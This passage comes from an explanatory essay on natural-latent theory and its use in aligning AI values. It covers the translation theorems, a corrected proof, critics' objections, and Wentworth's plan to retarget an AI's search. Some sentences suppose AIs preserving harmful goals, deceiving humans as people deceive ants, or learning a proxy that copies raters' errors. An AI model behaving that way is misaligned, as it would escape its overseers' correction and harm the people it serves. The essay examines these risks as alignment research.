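The natural-latent theorems start from a latent that already meets the conditions, so they don't show how often the world contains one. Soares had raised a similar problem with another of Wentworth's results, the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which assumes that a small summary of the data exists and derives a simple form for the probability distribution. Soares thought that the existence of the summary was what needed explaining, and Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap. Soares also expected that a definition loose enough to cover windows would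 include a great many abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals would decide which of them it used.

### What survives an ontology shift

Wentworth and Lorell apply the result to scientific theories as well as to pairs of minds. Suppose an old theory and a new one make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and the new theory's latents fully explain how those parts are related. Then any natural latent of the old theory is a function of the new theory's latents. A scientist could use this to check whether a concept is likely to outlast the current theory without knowing which theory will come next.

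The guarantee covers only observables on which the old and new models agree, and both models must divide those observables into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. People usually adopt a new theory because it predicts something differently, so some concepts will fall outside the guarantee. But the theories don't have to agree about everything. Relativity and Newtonian physics make nearly the same predictions for slow objects in weak gravity, and a given concept may depend only on those predictions.

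Demski's example of depression shows how a concept can fail the test. Neither a person's sleep nor their mood on a given day is enough on its own to tell whether they are depressed, so depression is not redundant across those two symptoms. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an AI with a detailed network of symptoms could recover the concept. Depression might still be a natural latent over richer observables, such as two long stretches of the same person's life.

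Even where the guarantee applies, it covers only the information in a latent as a whole, not individual concepts. Alice's latent is a function of all of Bob's latent, and Bob may have no single variable for it. For example, the natural latent over two patches of the gear is roughly the pair (rotation speed, temperature). The pair (rotation speed × temperature, temperature) contains the same information, so it is just as natural. The theorem rules out using the product alone, because the two patches would still share information that the product leaves out, but it doesn't imply that a mind will represent speed and temperature separately, which was the harder part of the convergence claim.

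### The choice of variables

Chan, Lang and Jenner objected in 2023 that all of Wentworth's definitions depend on how one divides a system into variables. In their example, two particles are either both to the left of some point or both to the right of it. If the variables are the two positions, the side is redundant, because either position is enough to determine it. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles. The side can't be inferred from the separation, so it is no longer redundant in these variables.

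Wentworth answered that the causal structure of the universe strongly favours dividing it into small regions of space and time. On this view, variables that mix the states of five distant regions make no sense, and a mind's senses would not normally mix those states. How a mind describes each region internally doesn't matter, since redescribing a region leaves its information unchanged. The critics still thought centre of mass and separation were a reasonable description, and many small local changes of variable can add up to one that isn't local.

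Wentworth's reply works fairly well for humans and robots with cameras, which both receive light from particular places. It is less clear how the reply applies to an AI that learns mostly from text. The 2025 paper assumes a shared division, so the theorem is not evidence that one exists.

### The cost of computing a translation

The theorem also leaves out how hard a translation is to compute. Chan, Lang and Jenner's example was a one-way permutation, a scrambling function that is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. Bob could use a scrambled copy of X₁ as his latent. The copy would keep all the information in X₁, so it would still be a mediator and Alice's natural latent would still be a function of it, but Alice and Bob might never be able to compute that function.

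Wentworth fully agreed with this criticism and said he was mainly working on how abstractions are represented. The paper two years later still proves only that a translation exists. A real AI is unlikely to scramble its own concepts, because it has to use them, but a milder version of the problem seems more likely. A reviewer of the 2023 post suggested that a mind with plenty of computing power might replace "tree" with a complete catalogue of kinds of tree. The catalogue would contain all the information, but someone looking inside the AI for the concept of a tree might have trouble finding it.

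### A withdrawn proof and its replacement

The 2023 post used a looser, "stochastic" form of redundancy, in which each observable has to give as much information about the latent as both do together, though the latent itself can stay uncertain. In a commenter's example, a bathroom's temperature affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether someone gets goose pimples. If both happen below roughly the same temperature, the mirror reveals almost everything about the temperature that the skin does, but neither reveals its exact value. The exact temperature is then a stochastic natural latent. Whether the room is cold enough for fog would be a "deterministic" one, which meets the stricter condition in the 2025 paper.

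When the stochastic conditions hold exactly, a deterministic natural latent always exists, because one can strip out the leftover noise. Finding one is harder when the conditions hold only approximately. For 1,000 rolls of a die, the die's bias is approximately a stochastic natural latent. Replacing the bias with the exact frequency of each number removes the uncertainty, but the frequencies are not a natural latent. Someone who knows them and 999 of the rolls can work out the last roll, so the rolls are no longer independent given the latent.

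Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that an approximate stochastic natural latent always implies a deterministic one with a comparable error. Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, but deterministic ones give a cleaner guarantee about translation. They published a proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found a fatal flaw in one step while trying to improve the proof's error bound, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair it. The translation theorem doesn't depend on this proof because it assumes a deterministic latent, but Wentworth and Lorell lost their reason for thinking that this stricter assumption doesn't make the theorem less general.

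The forum version of *Natural Latents* still calls the problem open, but Lorell solved it in August 2026. After about a month of work with AI models, he completed a new proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. The withdrawn proof had given a factor of 9.

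The size of the factor matters in practice. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, a factor of 1,771 allows a deterministic error of up to 1.77 bits, and that bound is useless for a concept that contains only one bit. Later improvements brought the factor down to 96, which would allow an error of about 0.1 bits. The factor can't fall below 1.948, and Lorell expects the true value to be around 2.

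### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) addresses a similar question but allows many latents at once. Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), compares it with Claude Shannon's information theory, which deals with how to encode a body of information in full. Condensation instead sorts the information so that someone can answer a typical question by looking up a small part of it. Each latent has a label showing which observables it helps to explain, and a model scores well if every group of observables needs little information beyond its own content. A natural latent is a special case, with one latent shared by all the observables.

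Two models with perfect scores have matching concepts if a "concept" means a latent together with all the latents above it, which cover wider sets of observables. Suppose the air around the gear has the same temperature as the gear. Temperature then covers both, while rotation speed covers only the gear. Two perfect models would agree on temperature by itself, but they would have to agree on rotation speed only in combination with temperature, so one of them could still use the product of the two. Condensation therefore separates some concepts that a single natural latent combines, though it too requires both models to divide the world into the same observables.

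## Whether shared concepts would keep values well defined

Even if many concepts translate from one mind to another, human values benefit only if they depend on those concepts and an AI can be made to act on them. The argument from shared concepts to stable values has four premises:

- The inputs to human values are natural abstractions.
- A more capable AI still represents these abstractions after its ontology shifts.
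- People can locate them inside the AI.
- People can tie the AI's goals to them.

If the AI keeps the right concepts, the utility function u stays well defined in its world-model, even if nobody can find those concepts. Getting the AI to act on u requires all four premises.

### The inputs to human values

Wentworth initially put the probability that the natural abstraction hypothesis and the premise about inputs were both true at about 70 per cent. He later raised this to at least 85 per cent in a comment correcting a reader who thought the figure covered human values. He was less sure that "human values" is a natural abstraction, mainly because values differ so much between distant cultures. For example, people in different cultures may share the concept of liberty but disagree about why it matters and how much of it to trade for other things.

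Answering the pointers problem requires only that the inputs to the utility function u be shared concepts, because u is well defined in a new model whenever its inputs are, even if u is peculiar. But an AI that shared people's concepts would still have to learn u from them, including how they weigh liberty against safety.

Nobody has worked through the theory for most of the concepts that matter here. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a June 2026 post by someone studying natural latents, criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for reusing the same few examples, such as gases, dogs, trees, teacups and biased coins. They rarely discuss friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. The post proposes test cases that start with balls, oranges and a particular dog, Fido, and end with monogamy and consciousness. It leaves verbs, adjectives and relations such as causation for later, and has not started on how parts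 make up wholes. Since the post is a plan of work, it doesn't show that the theory fails for concepts like monogamy.

Comments on the post suggest why such concepts may be harder. One commenter doubted that "chair" is natural, since rocking chairs and airplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Another gave the example of "honesty". We don't call it dishonest to deceive ants with a trap, perhaps because people don't communicate with ants, and the commenter worried that a superintelligent AI might think of humans the same way. A third pointed out that words like "honesty", "pest" and "flourishing" have approval or disapproval built into them. A wartime ambush is at most a borderline case of dishonesty, partly because people sometimes approve of ambushes.

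Chairs are probably an easier case than honesty, because an AI that never sits down can still use the concept of a chair to predict where people will sit. An AI could also learn to predict what people will call honest. But the concept it learned would match people's judgments even when they were mistaken, whereas someone who values honesty doesn't just want things to be called honest.

### Borderline cases

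Two minds could also share a concept but disagree about its edges. A commenter on *The Plan: 2022 Update* (2022), one of Wentworth's yearly progress reports, worried that people's survival might depend on questions like whether a palm tree is a tree. Wentworth replied that natural abstractions are clusters, described by features such as their average and spread, rather than definitions with sharp boundaries. The commenter answered that these features would vary slightly with the training data and that most of the risk would come from the borderline cases this variation affected.

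Small differences are harmless if they have only small effects on utility. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) makes this point about objectives in general. Let v be the AI's version of u, and suppose that the two differ by at most ε for every outcome. If a is the best outcome according to v and b is the best according to u, then

u(a) ≥ v(a) − ε ≥ v(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε.

The AI's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one. Serious trouble arises only if v is badly wrong somewhere. In Wentworth's example, planners judged a Soviet factory by the number of nails it made, so it made useless thumbtacks. When the planners switched to judging it by the weight of its output, it made useless lumps of metal.

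This answers the worry about palm trees, since how we classify them affects little of what people value. It works less well for "person". A human and an AI might agree about everyone now alive and disagree about whether a digital copy of someone is a person. If the AI could make billions of copies, v and u would differ enormously, so we can't infer that ε is small from the fact that a concept is natural.

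### After an ontology shift

The translation theorem guarantees that a natural latent is a function of the latents in a better model, under conditions that include agreement about the observables, but the AI may still lack a separate variable for it. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect one. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it, so a system with limited capacity for passing information around would tend to use it. This argument gets weaker as AIs get more memory. A natural latent is also the largest redundant latent, because as a mediator it determines every other redundant latent, so a system that has to reason well even when some of its inputs are unreliable would tend to keep track of it.

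A more capable AI will also predict some things better than people do, so its model and theirs will agree only approximately. Wentworth said in a comment that the theorem isn't always robust to such approximation, although a version for idealised learners is. A commenter suggested that if the result could be extended, an approximate translation would exist wherever the AI predicts only slightly better than people. The extended result still wouldn't cover areas where the AI predicts much better, which might include human psychology.

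In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth suggests that if natural abstraction failed completely, a faithful translation of a human concept might be too long to fit inside the AI. Giving the AI human values would then be impossible, however good the tools for editing it were.

### An AI that keeps its own goals

An AI that improves its own world-model has a similar problem with its goals. Alice is now the earlier version of the AI and Bob the later one. This case is easier in some ways, because the AI can keep a copy of its old model instead of inferring it from behaviour. It may also keep the same sensors and the same division of the world into observables. Before the shift, it can check which of its latents are natural and define its goals in terms of those.

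Suppose the AI's utility u depends only on an exact natural latent Λ, and its later model uses a latent Λ′. If the theorem's conditions hold, then Λ = g(Λ′) for some function g, and the later AI can use u(g(Λ′)) as its utility. Each value of Λ′ gives exactly one value of Λ, so the AI doesn't need to average over several old states, as De Blanc's method does when a new state doesn't match any one of them. With an approximate natural latent, some uncertainty about the value of Λ would remain.

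The AI would still have to compute g, which could be hard, and the theorem doesn't cover goals that depend on predictions the new theory has changed. An AI with harmful goals could also use the same method to keep them.

### Concepts with no referent

Some concepts, like the ghosts in Wentworth's original example, have nothing to translate into. Wentworth expects few such cases if natural abstractions work as he thinks, and wants the translation to return an error for them rather than a wrong answer. But some could be important. One commenter cited the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who argues that the idea of conscious experience may be such a concept. If so, much of ethics would depend on a concept that can't be translated.

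Natural latents also might not produce the error. Suppose a community in two valleys infers its ancestors' anger from failed harvests. In its model, a failed harvest in either valley is enough to reveal the anger, and nothing else connects the two harvests. An AI makes the same predictions but explains the failures by drought. Anger is then a natural latent over the two harvests, so it is a function of the AI's latent, and the translation returns "drought" without any error. The theorem preserves the information in the latent, but it doesn't preserve the believers' intended reference to their ancestors. An AI asked to calm the ancestors would therefore water the fields.

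Demski objected to imposing any general solution from outside, because how to deal with a failed concept depends on the preferences of the person who has it. People have often had to stop believing in things they valued. Demski wants an AI to learn which ways of handling this they would endorse, which may differ from what they actually do.

Demski also thinks that an AI should use people's beliefs as well as their utility function. An AI that believes the moon is made of blue cheese may make plans that a person has no reason to trust, even if it has a perfect copy of that person's utility function. If the person trusts the AI's way of learning about the world, an AI that starts from the person's beliefs will trust it too, so using those beliefs has no disadvantage in that case. Human beliefs are often badly wrong, and many readers disliked an earlier version of this idea, so Demski proposes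 using the beliefs that people would endorse on reflection.

Wentworth agreed that the best solution would need something like this, since there is no obviously correct way to handle the errors, but he expected a general translation method to cover most cases. Demski's approach is better suited to ghosts, because it offers a way to decide what to do after the translation fails. But it assumes that people have a settled view about how to revise their beliefs and values. The community in Demski's example, whose morality rests on pleasing its ancestors, could react to the truth in several ways and may have no such view.

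Kosoy's alternative avoids translation by fixing one ontology at the start. This ontology has a set of states, a reward for each state, and rules that give a range of probabilities, rather than exact ones, for how one state leads to another. Every hypothesis the agent considers later can be much more detailed, but it must include a map from its own states to the original ones that respects these rules. The reward for a detailed state is the reward for the original state it maps to, so utility is well defined under every hypothesis. For example, if the original states include "warm room" and "cold room", a quantum theory is acceptable only if it comes with a rule for which quantum states count as a warm room.

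Like Demski, Kosoy wants the AI to start from the user's beliefs, which raises the question of how it could do better than a user who already acts almost perfectly on them. Kosoy answers that the AI has different sensors and tools, including a computer it can program, so it can consider hypotheses that the user can't.

The drawback of Kosoy's approach is that the original ontology can never change. If it includes ghosts, every later hypothesis has to include something that counts as a ghost, and no evidence could lead the agent to drop the concept. The approach would work well for an agent whose basic categories are loose enough to fit any world it might be in. Human categories may not be like that, since people sometimes lose their belief in God.

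### Finding a target and redirecting the search

Wentworth's plan for using shared concepts has three steps. Researchers would first learn enough about abstraction to read an AI's internal concepts reliably, then look through those concepts for a good target, and finally "retarget the search". The last step assumes that a capable AI contains a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal and looks for ways to achieve it. Researchers would replace that goal with the concept they had chosen. If the plan worked, it would solve what Ngo called the motivation problem.

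In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth gives a roughly 10 per cent chance that developers could align an AI just by rewarding good behaviour and fixing problems as they appear. He expects the AI to have the right concepts, but human raters make systematic errors, and the concept that best predicts their ratings includes those errors.

To locate a human concept in a network, researchers need a precise description of the concept and need to know which of the network's structures represent concepts. One technique edits a network's factual knowledge by adjusting a small component, for instance so that the network places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wentworth objects that such components usually mix several meanings, because researchers chose them for convenience instead of discovering the network's own units. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents natural latents as a way to connect a network's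 model to a human's, but knowing that a translation exists doesn't tell researchers where to look. Wentworth hopes for a "grand theorem" showing that certain structures in trained systems come to match natural abstractions in their environment. Researchers could then look for corresponding structures in brains and networks.

Researchers would also have to decide which concept to look for. In 2022 Wentworth shifted his target from human values towards corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it. He said that experiments would have to show which targets an AI's internal language can express, and guessed that "user intention" was more likely to be among them than "human values". With a target like this, settling the premise about human values is less urgent, because people could correct the AI's mistakes about them later, but the concept of correction would still have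 to survive the AI's ontology shifts.

Other researchers doubt that an AI would have a search process that anyone could redirect. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, argued that general search is less efficient than specialised rules of thumb, and that training strongly favours efficiency. Another commenter argued that most of what the chess program Stockfish knows about good positions would be useless if its goal were changed from winning to having as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that a system can often generate rules of thumb for a new goal by ignoring some of the problem's constraints. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives straight-line distance as a guide to any destination in it. Shah accepted that a system could work this way but still expected real ones to depend much more on specialised knowledge.

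A similar dispute followed Wentworth's 2025 report. One critic argued that human values are spread messily across the whole mind, and that a capable AI's values probably will be too. If someone living alone on an island were edited to spend much of the next 50 years on one problem in number theory, they would sooner or later ask why they were working on it. Removing their ability to ask such questions would probably also damage the thinking they need to solve the problem. A defender pointed out that people can plan for goals they don't have almost as well as for their own, which suggests that planning is separate from goals. The critic agreed about short periods but not about decades. The defender's point is good evidence that an AI's planning ability could serve a different goal for a while, but it doesn't show that the new goal would last as the AI learns and changes, which the plan requires.

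Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, supports a version of the plan but thinks it leaves major problems unsolved. In his version, researchers would find a concept in the AI's world-model and set its value by hand. Byrnes described one "lousy way" to do this, in which the AI watches videos while people label the moments that show human flourishing. In a new situation, a person who asks whether something counts as flourishing can use all of their moral reasoning, which depends on human drives. The AI would only check whether the situation resembles its concept, so it could reach a very different answer.

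A commenter replied that this underrates how well current AIs extend human moral judgements to new situations. The reply is fair for situations people can still judge, but less reassuring about futures they have never considered. If Byrnes is right, better methods for finding concepts would not be enough, because the main problem is how the AI would apply a concept once researchers have found it. Wentworth has also written that the plan doesn't seem robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

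### Progress on the plan

Wentworth's yearly reports describe faster progress in theory than in practice. He had hoped to have efficient programs for finding abstractions in simulations by mid-2022, but attempts on the Game of Life, a simple world simulated on a grid, basically failed. *The Plan: 2022 Update* acknowledges that this pattern can be a sign of theory losing touch with reality, but says the gap seemed too small to worry about at the time.

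The main advance of 2023 was natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell then spent three to four months trying to build an image editor that would let users change natural latents inside an image-generating network, for example to move one person's head. It didn't work very well, and they later called the project a major mistake because they learned so little from it. At the end of 2024 Wentworth put the chance of a good outcome below 50 per cent, and he had largely given up hope that the wider field would soon speed up. He and Lorell estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track.

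*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) describes natural latents as a major foothold and says that the search for the next one is "wide open". The theory helps identify what information a high-level description should contain, but not how to represent that information or what laws connect the high-level variables. How networks represent the structure of their environment is even less clear. Lorell's August 2026 proof strengthened the mathematics of natural latents but did not address these questions.

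One commenter on the 2025 update thought progress was slow by Wentworth's own standards, and accused him of jumping from a few examples to a general theory instead of studying particular concepts closely. Another guessed that thousands of people in history had contributed as much as Wentworth to our understanding of concepts, but admitted that this was mostly an impression. The first commenter strongly disagreed and rated Wentworth's broader thinking about alignment very highly. The criticism about examples is more useful because it fits the gaps that *A Test Suite for Concepts* identified six months later. A practical next step, then, is to work through a concept like friendship as carefully as Wentworth and Lorell have worked through a biased coin.
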